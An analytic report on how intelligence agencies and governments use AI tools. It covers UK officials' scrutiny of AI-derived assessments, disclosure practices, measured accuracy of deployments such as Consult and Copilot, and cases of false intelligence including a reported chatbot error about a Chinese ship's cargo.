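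An official who freezes because some of the evidence came from AI may ignore a sound warning. If most of the 16 people in a meeting defer to two or three technically minded colleagues, the group has only two or three independent opinions about the model, and a mistake by one of those colleagues could mislead everyone else.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the officials may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. People who attend an exercise about AI will naturally look for faults in the AI. The exercise also had no second group that received the same material from a human source, so the finding of unusually close scrutiny relies on a comparison with normal practice, which the exercise did not measure. In the experiments on machine advice, people often followed wrong recommendations, so officials who say they want corroboration may not insist on it when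 they are busy.

Both samples were small, and neither was random. The British intelligence analysis profession has more than 1,700 members, according to the Joint Intelligence Organisation's website. The research also ended in January 2024, when ChatGPT had been public for only 14 months. Officials who have since used such tools every day may be less wary, and Hughes and colleagues expected them to ask for less assurance as AI became familiar. Asking for less would be reasonable if the tools had a record of accuracy. Familiarity alone is a poor reason, because someone can use a translation tool daily for a year without learning how often it was wrong.

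### The duty to cover all the evidence

Hughes and colleagues also use the profession's own rules to argue for AI. Under PHIA's standards, an assessment should draw on all available and relevant sources. Interviewees said that time pressure already confines analysts to the sources that look most relevant, and that they make too little use of open material. Hughes and colleagues argue that if someone can demonstrate that AI yields insights other methods miss, an agency that has the tool and declines to use it is breaking the standard. One interviewee warned that failing to use it could lead to an "intelligence failure".

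Avoiding AI can also be risky, because analysts may not have time to read all the relevant evidence. Suppose 40,000 documents in the local language mention a new airfield, and the analysts have time to read 400. Their assessment could be free of machine errors and still miss a freight contract mentioned in the documents they didn't read.

But the argument depends on the tool having been shown to be reliable. The study's own summary omits this condition and concludes only that choosing not to use AI risks breaching the standard. An untested tool creates no duty to use it, because nobody yet knows how much of what it returns is wrong. An analyst without a reliable tool can report the gap by writing that her team has read 1 per cent of the documents. This is worse than reading them, but it is honest, and PHIA already expects analysts to identify critical gaps.

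The duty of comprehensive coverage also justifies some uses of AI much better than others. Translation and sorting let analysts use documents they would otherwise never have opened. Drafting software adds no sources, so a manager can cite this duty as a reason to have a model write the key judgements only if the analysts spend the hours they save on more reading.

Hughes and colleagues warn that corroborating AI output by hand could use up the time that the tools save. The officials' demand for corroboration is therefore in tension with the argument for using AI to cover more material. If the software finds 60 promising documents and a linguist can verify only 10 before the deadline, the analyst has to decide whether the other 50 count as evidence.

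### When the reader should know

The officials in the exercise could question the AI material because the researchers had told them AI had been used to produce it. A minister reading a finished report may not be told this, and there is no agreement on when ministers should be.

Most of the people Hughes and colleagues consulted thought that a final assessment would usually need to say only that AI had contributed. Some uses would not need even that, such as when software merely helped to confirm a source, because a note about it could distract a busy reader. One interviewee feared that describing a tool in detail would lead decision-makers to give it too much weight and neglect other evidence. Analysts must already allow for a model's error rate before they state a judgement, so a warning about the same errors might lead a minister to allow for them a second time.

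An assessment may depend so heavily on an AI output that it fails if the output is wrong. Hughes and colleagues accept that the reader may then need to know more, but they leave PHIA to set the threshold for this.

The case for not telling policymakers that AI was used is convincing when a person has fully checked its work. If a search tool finds a construction contract and the analyst reads the contract herself, the minister loses little by not hearing about the tool. The case is much weaker for unchecked work, because the officials in the exercise wanted corroboration from sources other than AI. Suppose a classifier identifies bombers in a photograph and an intercepted call seems to confirm it. If AI also translated the call and nobody mentions this, the minister will think she has the independent corroboration she asked for.

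Analysts could decide whether to mention an AI output by asking whether the key judgement would change if that output were wrong. For example, an assessment that a runway is "likely" to be for bombers should mention that AI translated a call if the judgement would drop to "unlikely" without it, but need not if the judgement would still be "likely". This test works badly when AI sorts documents, because nobody knows what the filter discarded. In that case, the analyst could report how the material was chosen, for example that software picked 400 of 40,000 documents and analysts read only those.

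The wording of a disclosure about AI use matters as much as the threshold for including one. "AI was used in preparing this assessment" will soon be true of nearly every paper, and it doesn't help a minister decide what to doubt. A more useful disclosure would be "This judgement depends on one intercepted call, which software translated and no linguist has checked", because the minister can see what could be wrong and how to put it right. PHIA's 2025 standards leave the choice to analysts, who should record their methods but only "may" refer to them in the product.

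Hughes and colleagues also propose a way to condense technical doubts in stages for the minister. The analyst would start with detailed measures such as error rates and the origin of the training data. She would reduce these to the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, and then to a single rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would help her choose both the probability term and the statement of analytic confidence.

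A single rating is easy to use, but it can hide the figure that matters. For example, if a classifier correctly classifies 98 per cent of English posts and 58 per cent of Russian ones, and four-fifths of the test posts are in English, its overall accuracy is 90 per cent. A minister asking about a Russian-language campaign needs to know that accuracy on Russian posts is only 58 per cent.

Using one rating for two purposes is also risky, because British analysts state likelihood and analytic confidence separately. An analyst should adjust the likelihood to account for a model's known error rate, but lower her confidence if nobody has tested the model on this kind of material. If she merges the two problems into one rating, she can no longer tell which adjustment to make.

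### What became of the recommendations

Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations. It is unclear from public documents whether the government had carried out any of them by October 2026. According to the UK government's *AI will be key to future national security decision making* (2024), the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, promised on the day the study appeared to "carefully consider" its findings. His government left office less than three months later. The announcement also cited existing government-wide guidance on using generative AI safely.

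PHIA published its analytical standards and its guidance on explaining uncertainty in March 2025, 11 months after the study. Neither contains wording specific to AI. In January 2026, the Joint Intelligence Organisation's website described analyst training and projects on emerging technologies but did not mention AI briefings or accreditation. The nearest public parallel to an accreditation scheme is the UK MoD's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive that covers the quality, safety and assurance of AI across the ministry. It presumably applies to Defence Intelligence, but it is not a programme for accrediting the tools of every body that writes assessments.

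| Recommendation | Who would act | Public evidence by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard wording for AI-related doubts, and a threshold for mentioning AI | PHIA | Absent from the guidance published in March 2025 |
| Plain assessments for all readers, with technical detail on request | All assessment bodies | Unclear |
| A review of the AI training that analysts need | The Intelligence Assessment Academy | The academy trains analysts, but it is unclear whether it did this review |
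| Basic AI training for decision-makers and their staff | Not specified | Unclear |
| Short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings | The Joint Intelligence Organisation and the National Security Secretariat, with government scientists | Unclear |
| Accreditation of AI systems, with each organisation approving them for particular problems | PHIA for the principles, technical authorities for the testing | A defence directive covers some of the same ground |

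Some of this work may have happened in secret. Hughes and colleagues could not discuss how far the assessment bodies already used AI, because their report was unclassified. Parliament's ability to find out was also limited. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament, which oversees the Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, records in its *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) that it ceased to exist for more than six months because of the general election, starting on 30 May 2024, about five weeks after the study came out. It also says that problems with its staffing, governance and remit left it at times unable to perform its statutory functions. Before the election, a research programme run across the intelligence agencies had been putting money and expertise into speeding up AI adoption in national security.

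Some of the six recommendations would help less than they seem to, even if the government adopted them all. The official who felt unable to decide would probably not know which technical details to request, while the confident officials would read the annex and lead the discussion again. Any doubt that could change the decision should therefore be in the main text. Optional briefings have a similar weakness, since the people who most need them may be the most likely to skip them. Hughes and colleagues recall that Boris Johnson struggled during the pandemic with statistics that were central to his decisions, even though he had scientific advisers.

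One official called for an authoritative statement of a model's strengths and weaknesses, which accreditation would provide. Accreditation could also reassure officials too much, because an accredited translation tool can still mistranslate a crucial sentence, and an update may change how it performs after testing. Hughes and colleagues partly allow for this by having each organisation approve a system for a specific problem, so a tool approved for news articles would need separate approval for intercepted calls.

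### Practitioners' arguments in 2026

By 2026 American practitioners were asking much the same questions. A contributor to The Cipher Brief lists four, which he or she credits to Ellis of the CIA. They are how agencies should source and validate AI-assisted analysis, how much confidence should accompany a machine's findings, how analysts should separate what AI has synthesised from what a person has judged, and what standards should apply to AI-generated content in finished intelligence. The contributor also claims that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, but does not identify them. The contributor argues from experience and gives no error rates, so the essay is evidence of what worries practitioners but not of how often errors occur.

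Its main argument is that methods and review now hold agencies back more than technology does. The contributor imagines an ambassador with 30 minutes before a meeting, who asks an AI system for the current threat picture, tests an assumption and receives a validated assessment. It is hard to tell what "validated" could mean here. Engineers can test the system in advance, and analysts can approve the reports it draws on, but if the ambassador asks something new, a person has at most half an hour to check the answer. The British proposal for a briefing just before a decision is slower, but it puts an expert in front of the official.

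Another contributor to The Cipher Brief wants sourcing standards to require a record of the data that went into a model, the prompts and the reasons for choosing that model. This would mainly help reviewers and auditors, because few ministers would read a list of prompts. For example, a reviewer who found that an analyst had asked for evidence that the runway was for bombers would know to run the question again in neutral terms. The contributor also warns that analysts can end up following standards just to satisfy the bureaucracy, and keeping a log that nobody reads would be an example of this.

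In The Cipher Brief, practitioners who build AI-based intelligence programmes argue that a large enough collection of structured analytic judgements could let analysts express conclusions as calibrated numerical probabilities instead of words. Such a collection might answer PHIA's objection to numerical probabilities for questions that come up often, such as whether a routine exercise will end on schedule. It would help little with questions about a rival's first bomber base, because it would contain few comparable cases.

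Labels and logs also cannot fully show how a model affects an analyst's thinking. Its prose sounds authoritative, and if she consults it before forming her own view, it may determine which explanations she considers. She could then write every word herself and truthfully report that no AI drafted the assessment. Newer analysts may be especially exposed if they take their questions to a model instead of an experienced colleague, who would have made them defend their reasoning. This is a possibility, not a measured effect, and the opposite could also happen. A colleague can lead an analyst to settle on a view too early, and a model asked for five rival explanations may suggest one that everyone in the office had overlooked.

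## Systems in use: what has been measured about speed and accuracy

Governments publish far more about how many people use their AI systems and how fast the systems work than about how often the output is wrong. Civilian departments have released some evaluations with methods and numbers. Intelligence agencies have mostly given speeches, which indicate what officials plan but are weak evidence of how well the tools perform.

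### The CIA's report and its planned co-workers

When Ellis disclosed the CIA's first AI-generated report on 9 April 2026, he also said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. According to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, they covered areas such as data processing and translation. The total doesn't show how many projects worked or whether any of them improved an assessment.

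The accounts of the speech in Defense One, Semafor and The Decoder omit what the report was about, how many errors it contained, how long anyone spent reviewing it and whether it reached a policymaker. A blog post by someone who heard the speech, carried by Legal Tech Monitor (2026), calls the report a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that recruits and runs foreign sources. If that is right, the report was probably raw reporting, such as a write-up of what a source said, and analysts would have weighed it before a president saw any conclusion drawn from it.

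That would make the disclosure less dramatic, but an error in raw reporting can still carry through to the finished product. The post is weak evidence, though, because it describes a doubling of the CIA's technology reporting as a 200 per cent increase and says triage agents are already at work, which Defense One reported as a plan.

Semafor reports that the AI co-workers should be in all of the CIA's analytic platforms within two years. One of their planned tasks, comparing drafts with tradecraft standards, would be fairly easy to test. The agency could run the software on old drafts that human reviewers had marked up, then count the faults it missed and the false alarms it raised. The software would probably be good at detecting a sentence that combines a likelihood with a confidence level, which Directive 203 forbids. It would be worse at detecting that two cited reports rest on the same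 intercept, because the wording of the draft doesn't show this.

In June 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe said the agency's general approach was to "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct" (*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). He gave a figure for speed, nearly 400 technology acquisitions in six months, but none for accuracy. Experimenting is reasonable when mistakes show up quickly, as they do when a search tool returns nothing useful. But a forecast about a rival's weapons might take years to prove wrong, and by then analysts could have used the same tool on hundreds of other papers. To correct course in such cases, the agency would have to measure the tool's errors before events reveal them.

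### OSIRIS and open sources

The CIA's OSIRIS tool is better documented because it works on unclassified material. Bajak (2024) reported in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* that thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies were using OSIRIS. It writes annotated summaries of public and commercially available data, and analysts can ask a chatbot further questions. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, said analysts had to be able to identify "with absolute certainty" where information came from. He also advised treating language models like a "crazy, drunk friend" because they invent things.

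The annotations should help, since an analyst who doubts a sentence can check its source. How much they help depends on how often analysts do this, and neither that figure nor an error rate for the summaries is public. Bajak describes OSIRIS as a tool for analysts, who know how to check a source. Its popularity with them is weak evidence of what would happen if a minister used it alone before a meeting. The evidence is too thin to support a Cipher Brief contributor's claim that OSIRIS proved such platforms are beginning to let policymakers question intelligence directly.

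Bajak also reports that in 2019 a contractor for the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, used AI to look for people and companies in the Chinese fentanyl trade. The search found twice as many companies and 400 per cent more people engaged in illegal or suspicious commerce than human-only analysis had. American officials shared the results with Beijing and urged a crackdown.

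Finding more suspects helps only if enough of them are real traffickers. Suppose human analysts name 100 people, 80 of them correctly, and the software flags 500, 200 of them correctly. The software has found more than twice as many traffickers, but only 40 per cent of its names are correct, compared with 80 per cent of the analysts'. The longer list is better for an investigator looking for leads, but it could be much worse for a diplomat about to give the names to another government.

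### Machine-generated imagery products

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has gone furthest in telling readers about its use of AI. In Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, described products that software produces and distributes without human involvement. They carry the label "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Whitworth said it was important for commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know that a product was machine-generated so that they could ask further questions.

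The label distinguishes between software interpreting the image and software sending out the product. The difference matters to a reader because automatic delivery of a person's judgement adds little doubt about whether the aircraft in the picture is a bomber. The agency would not release the template or its full text, so outsiders can't see how clearly the label makes this distinction.

The label is more informative than a general notice that AI contributed, but it covers only the product's origin. A president who reads "machine-generated" doesn't know whether such products are wrong one time in ten or one time in a thousand. As with the filter's flags, she would need to know what share of similar past detections proved right.

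NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among the achievements of NGA Maven, the agency's system for analysing imagery, better models that "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. The claim may be true, but it is hard to use without the test images and error rates. Software might outperform tired analysts at finding ships in clear weather but do worse than they do at finding camouflaged launchers.

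Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, said that the agency had accredited two AI models under a new scheme, but most of his figures were about speed. He said that the best way to judge the year was "to measure how quickly you're running inference", meaning how fast the models process data. One example was a set of 7,500 maps of Latin America. Each map took about two months under the old process, and the tools could now deliver one in 20 minutes.

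That is more than 4,000 times faster in elapsed time for a single map. For the whole set, Whitworth compared seven and a half years with a little over seven and a half weeks, about 52 times faster. Both figures can be true, because the old process must have had well over a hundred maps in production at once. But they would give a minister very different ideas of what automation can do, and neither shows how much time people spent checking the maps.

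Whitworth also gave one figure on errors, for a system that processes maritime safety messages. The system had cut preparation time by about 65 per cent, and staff were categorising 1,100 automated messages a day with 35 per cent fewer data-entry errors. It is encouraging that speed and accuracy improved together, but without the starting error rate the reader can't tell whether errors fell from 20 per thousand entries to 13 or from 200 to 130. Whether a ship's position was copied correctly is also much easier to score than a judgement about why the ship is there.

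### GenAI.mil

The largest deployment is GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon launched in December 2025 to give its staff access to commercial language models. It started with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok were being added by September 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). The reported number of users has grown very quickly, but the figures are not all measured the same way.

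The Department of War (the Pentagon's current name for itself) announced in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* that GenAI.mil had more than one million unique users two months after its launch. In June, DefenseScoop (2026) quoted the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying that 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people were "using AI every day", up from 80,000 users in December. At about the same time, the Department of War (2026) reported that over 1.6 million people had used GenAI.mil at least once.

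If both June figures were right, nearly everyone who had ever tried the platform would have been using it daily. That is unlikely, because the department reported "tens of millions" of prompts in the first six months. Even 99 million would average about 62 per person, or little more than two a week. Some people joined late, which lowers the average, but Michael's 1.5 million looks more like a count of everyone who had tried the platform than of daily users.

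Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that GenAI.mil had a total of 1.7 million users in July. By late September, it had more than 2 million users in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). If the weekly figure counts each person once, weekly use had overtaken the July total, which would be good evidence that staff find the platform useful or that their managers expect them to use it.

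Much of this use is probably routine. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* describes staff who praised the platform for writing memos, making slides and drafting award packages, and officials who worried about hallucinations, the false statements or invented sources that a language model presents as fact. An invented detail in an award package is embarrassing but rarely dangerous. Reports for Congress matter more, because members may rely on them when they vote on budgets and weapons. Hale (2026) reported in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* that officials boasted of using GenAI.mil to generate them.

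The Department of War also says that users have cut many tasks "from months to days", but it gives no measurements to support this. A report to Congress can take three months because several offices have to supply figures, object to one another's wording and approve the text. A language model can shorten the drafting but not the wait for approvals. If such a report now takes four days, either drafting caused most of the old delay, in which case the saving is real, or somebody has removed some of the checks, in which case it isn't.

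### Trials of summaries and Copilot

Civilian agencies have tried harder to measure quality. In early 2024 Amazon Web Services ran a trial for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the country's corporate regulator. A language model, Llama 2, and the commission's staff each summarised the same five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors who had not been told that AI was involved gave the staff's summaries 81 per cent of the available points and the model's 47 per cent. They also thought the model's summaries could create extra work, because someone would have to check them against the originals. Llama 2 is long out of date, so the trial is now mainly useful as an example of a fair test, in which assessors judged human and AI work in the same way.

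The British trials of Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel and other office programs, were much larger. The Government Digital Service gave it to 20,000 civil servants for three months in late 2024, and they estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. People may notice how quickly a draft appeared more readily than they remember the time they spent correcting it, and they can't report the time a colleague spent.

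The Department for Business and Trade ran a three-month pilot in the same period and reached a more cautious conclusion. Its staff also reported saving time, but the evaluation did not find robust evidence that this had made the department more productive. In a small set of observed tasks, people using Copilot wrote summaries and emails faster and better than people without it. Copilot users made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were less accurate. They were slower and less accurate at data analysis in Excel.

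A survey can report that individuals saved time even when their office did not. If an official finishes her slides seven minutes early but her manager spends ten minutes correcting them, she can honestly report saving seven minutes although the department has lost three. Staff may also use the time they save to read or to check other work, which could improve advice without increasing output, so a finding of no clear productivity gain does not mean that the time was wasted.

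### Consult

The UK government's Consult tool has been evaluated in more detail. The government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Officials normally read a sample, agree on a list of themes, and then mark which themes each response contains. Consult proposes the themes from the full set of responses, officials edit the list, and a language model assigns themes to each answer.

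In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested Consult on a live Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as Botox. The consultation drew responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. Six officials divided the answers among themselves, so only one official checked each answer and corrected Consult's themes where necessary. The evaluators work for the Incubator for AI, the government team that built the tool, but they published enough detail for readers to question their conclusions.

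Their main measure was the F1 score, which for each answer is:

F1 = 2 × themes in common / (themes chosen by Consult + themes chosen by the reviewer)

If Consult assigns themes A and B to an answer and the reviewer wants A, B and C, the score is 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.8. The average score was 0.76, and the reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60 per cent of the answers. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers' choices scored 0.81 when compared with each other, and the two chose exactly the same themes 62 per cent of the time. Sorting opinions depends partly on judgement, so a perfect score could not be expected.

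Makinson and colleagues conclude that Consult came close to the human standard. The comparison probably overstates Consult's performance, because the two scores come from different evaluations and the Scottish reviewers saw Consult's themes before choosing their own. A reviewer who would have chosen themes A and C may accept A and B because B is also defensible. The reviewers do seem to have read the responses, since they took longer over long ones and made changes to more of them, but Consult's suggestions could still have influenced them. A fairer test would have some officials sort the same responses without seeing Consult's themes.

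The evaluation also compared how the themes ranked, because a minister is more likely to ask what the public's main concern was than how many people mentioned it. In most of the six questions, themes moved by an average of about one place or less, but in four questions a single theme moved four or five places. The evaluators used the second question as an illustration, and its leading themes were as follows.

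| Theme | Answers, according to Consult | Answers, after review |
|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 250 |
| B | 277 | 329 |
| C | 109 | 142 |

The same three themes lead both lists, but the first two are in reverse order. In a submission based on Consult alone, the minister would have read that A was the public's most common point, when the reviewers thought it was B. The order may not matter if both themes support the same policy, but it could matter a lot if A is a call for stricter licensing and B is a worry about its cost to small clinics.

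Consult did worst at identifying relevant points that none of its themes covered. It used the label "Other", meant for such points, 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. Reviewers sometimes applied the label by mistake or used it as a convenient place for negative comments, and most of the missing themes had appeared in the longer list that Consult first produced. But consultations are partly meant to tell officials things they had not thought of, and a tool that forces unfamiliar arguments into familiar categories makes the public's views look more predictable than they are.

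The government left out these qualifications when it announced that it would use Consult more widely. The evaluation had found "near-identical rankings" of themes, but the government claimed results identical to those of human officials, according to Great Driffield Radio's *AI tool used to test feelings about Botox will be rolled out*. This claim dropped the word "near" and the fact that the evaluation's phrase described the rankings, not the individual answers. People can overstate findings in this way without using a language model.

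### What checking costs

Great Driffield Radio also reports the government's projection that Consult could save 75,000 days of manual analysis a year, worth around £20 million in staffing. The actual saving depends on how much checking officials do. The reviewers in the Scottish test took a median of 23 seconds per answer, but the mean was probably longer because nearly a quarter of the answers took a minute or more.

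The table uses a hypothetical consultation with 10,000 written answers. The assumed times are 90 seconds for an official to sort an answer by hand and an average of 40 seconds to check Consult's version, but the last column uses the Scottish finding that reviewers changed the themes for 40 per cent of answers. The table leaves out the work of agreeing on the themes, which both methods require and which the Scottish officials found demanding and slow.

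| Method | Officials' time | Time saved | Answers left with themes a reviewer would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by hand | 250 hours | none | not applicable |
| Consult, every answer checked | 111 hours | 139 hours | none |
| Consult, one answer in ten checked | 11 hours | 239 hours | about 3,600 |
| Consult, no checking | none | 250 hours | about 4,000 |

Checking every answer takes up 44 per cent of the apparent saving. If the government's 75,000 days count only the sorting that officials would no longer do, and the same proportions held everywhere, checking would reduce the saving to about 42,000 days, which is still large. The saving would disappear if checking took as long as sorting, which could happen with long, technical submissions from companies and charities.

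Checking one answer in ten saves far more time, but it mainly shows how common errors are and leaves most of them uncorrected. Not all of the 3,600 answers are mistakes, given how often two people disagree, and many would cancel out in the totals. A department might sensibly accept them if it only wants to know the three biggest concerns, but it should not if it wants to find every response describing an injury.

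The reviewers wanted to move to checking only a share of the answers, but said they needed more confidence in the tool first. A well-chosen share would help more than a random one. In the second question, 84 of the 148 labels that reviewers removed were for theme A, so an official who checked only the 318 answers marked A would have found more than half of the wrong labels. Missing labels are harder to find. Reviewers added theme B to 70 answers where Consult had missed it, and an official who checked only the answers marked B would have found none of them.

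## Military cases: false or outdated intelligence that reached commanders and leaders

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies told their government that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which it did not. In late February 2026, a missile hit an Iranian school that American records still listed as a naval facility. That spring, according to CNN, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. AI had no part in the Iraq estimate, a central part in the ship report and an uncertain part in the school strike. Comparing the three cases helps separate the mistakes AI adds from those agencies were already making.

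### Iraq's weapons, 2002

The National Intelligence Council, which writes estimates for all the American intelligence agencies, produced the Iraq estimate in about three weeks. Congress voted to authorise war about ten days later. In the key judgements, the council stated without qualification that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" and expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes and expanding some of them. After the invasion in March 2003, American teams searched the country and found no stockpiles.

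In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee compared the estimate with the reports behind it and concluded that most of the major key judgements either overstated those reports or had no support in them. In 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, found that the agencies had been wrong in almost all their judgements about Iraq's banned weapons and had failed to tell policymakers how little good evidence they had.

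The judgement on chemical weapons rested on a chain of uncertain inferences. Satellite photographs showed a type of tanker truck at Iraqi ammunition depots. Analysts took the trucks for decontamination vehicles, which suggested that the depots held chemical weapons, and they read busier traffic there as a sign that Iraq was moving and making more of the weapons. But the trucks could have been there in case of fire, and the traffic looked busier partly because satellites had begun photographing the depots more often. The Senate committee called this "layering", which meant building one assessment on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. According to the key judgements, analysts had "little specific information" about the stockpile, yet they put it at probably 100 tonnes or more and possibly 500.

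The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested almost entirely on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. The German intelligence service handled him, and the CIA did not get to question him until 2004, but his claims filled almost 100 American reports. The estimate also drew on a second defector, whom the Pentagon's human intelligence service had declared a fabricator in a May 2002 notice. The service did not withdraw his earlier reports, and analysts kept using them.

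Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, and CIA analysts thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were probably for something else, and the tubes turned out to be for artillery rockets. The estimate recorded this dissent, but most agencies sided with the CIA, partly because the army's weapons specialists had wrongly advised that the tubes were a poor fit for rockets.

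The findings were stated with even less doubt as they spread. The agencies published an unclassified version of the estimate that left out many of the phrases, such as "we judge", that marked statements as opinion. The commission found that the president's daily briefs were, if anything, more alarmist than the estimate. False corroboration also arose without any shared AI model, since the commission found that the briefs' repeated headlines made a few sources look like many.

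The agencies had good reason to suspect that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons, because it had made them before 1991 and deceived inspectors about them. A judgement that Iraq "probably" had them would also have been wrong, but it would have given Congress a reason to ask about the evidence. Nobody knows whether that would have changed the vote, and the commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence. No check corrected the error before the invasion. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported in March 2003 that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, but the invasion began within two weeks.

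### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN that an intelligence report had circulated across the American military during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

CNN relied on unnamed sources, not all of whom described every step. The table is based on the CNN paragraphs quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) and the fuller retellings in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* and Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*.

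| Step | CNN's account | Number of sources |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting on the ship's manifest, its list of cargo | Not specified |
| Answer | The chatbot misidentified the cargo | Not specified |
| Write-up | The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, then sent it out | Not specified |
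| Plans | The military moved to intercept the ship | Four |
| Boarding party | Armed personnel prepared to board | Two |
| Aircraft | Military planes were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| Discovery | Just before the operation, officials looked into the report and found the AI use and the mistake | Not specified |

The most dramatic claim, that the report "almost started a war", has the least support. It comes from a single source, who also said the report was "entirely false". Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* (2026) points out that nothing public shows whether a boarding would have led to a clash. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, which seems a safer prediction. The claim that forces prepared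 to board because of a false report has better support, and would be serious by itself if true.

The retellings differ on who combined the secret and public information about the ship. In Hindustan Times, the chatbot "fused together" open sources and signals intelligence from government holdings. In The Indian Express, the analyst gave the chatbot a mixture of the two. In Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, the analyst used the chatbot to combine them.

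How the chatbot got the intercepts affects how an agency could prevent a repeat. An analyst who picked them out herself would have seen the evidence and had a chance to notice that it did not support the answer. If the chatbot searched government files on its own, she may never have read the intercepts it used. It would also have needed access to secret files, so it would be unlikely to be an ordinary public chatbot. CNN could not establish whether the tool was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. If so, which kind it was may matter more for secrecy than for accuracy.

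The kind of mistake is unclear too, because CNN could not find out what the cargo was. Several outlets call the error a hallucination, which would fit if the chatbot invented an item that was not on the manifest. But if the manifest listed high-strength aluminium tubes and the chatbot identified them as centrifuge parts, the error would be much the same as the one the CIA's analysts made in 2002. A link to the manifest would expose an invented item, but catching a misjudged one would probably take someone who knew about centrifuges.

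Using AI a second time added no evidence, but it probably made the mistake harder to see. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a long Romanian version of CNN's text, describes the standard report as a kind of document military officials trust. They have some reason to trust it, because such reports have usually come from a trained person who has weighed the sources. Here, the same format contained a chatbot's guess. Officials apparently learned of the AI use only when they investigated, so if the report carried a label, it was not prominent. If the report had clearly stated that a chatbot had identified the cargo and that no specialist had confirmed this, officials might have investigated before any aircraft took off.

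The analyst missed the error, and none of the accounts mentions a reviewer who approved the report before it went out. Perhaps nobody reviewed it, or perhaps a reviewer read the fluent text without its sources and found nothing wrong. A rule requiring review would fix the first problem but not the second.

It is also unclear whether the final check was standard procedure or happened by chance. The paragraphs that Slashdot quotes credit unnamed "officials" with digging deeper. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts, and Perfil reports that officials went back to the original data and found inconsistencies, but both details may be the outlets' own inferences. Officers who always re-examine the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship would be a dependable barrier against such errors, though a late and expensive one. But if the check happened only because someone was curious,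 the next false report could get through.

### Official responses to the ship report

The government has neither confirmed nor denied the story. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters where the reporting on the manifest originated, did not respond to CNN. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to the AFP story in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A defence official later told The Daily Beast, for its article *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the military does not comment on specific intelligence reports and that the department was committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". The department would presumably have made this statement of policy whether or not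 the story was true.

Within two days of CNN's story, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for investigations. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that they wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. They wanted inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to the facts about the ship report and the school strike. The senators sit on committees that oversee intelligence and defence, but their letter cites public reports and refers only to a "potential" hallucination, so it does not independently confirm the story. The many news articles do not confirm it either, because they all rely on the same CNN report.

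### The school in Minab, February 2026

The strike on a school in Minab, in south-eastern Iran, began with outdated intelligence. American records classified the building as a naval facility, but it had become an elementary school by 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an account in the Los Angeles Times. The strike killed an estimated 120 children. The Azerbaijani news agency Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026) puts the total at nearly 200 children and adults. American investigators thought their own forces were probably responsible.

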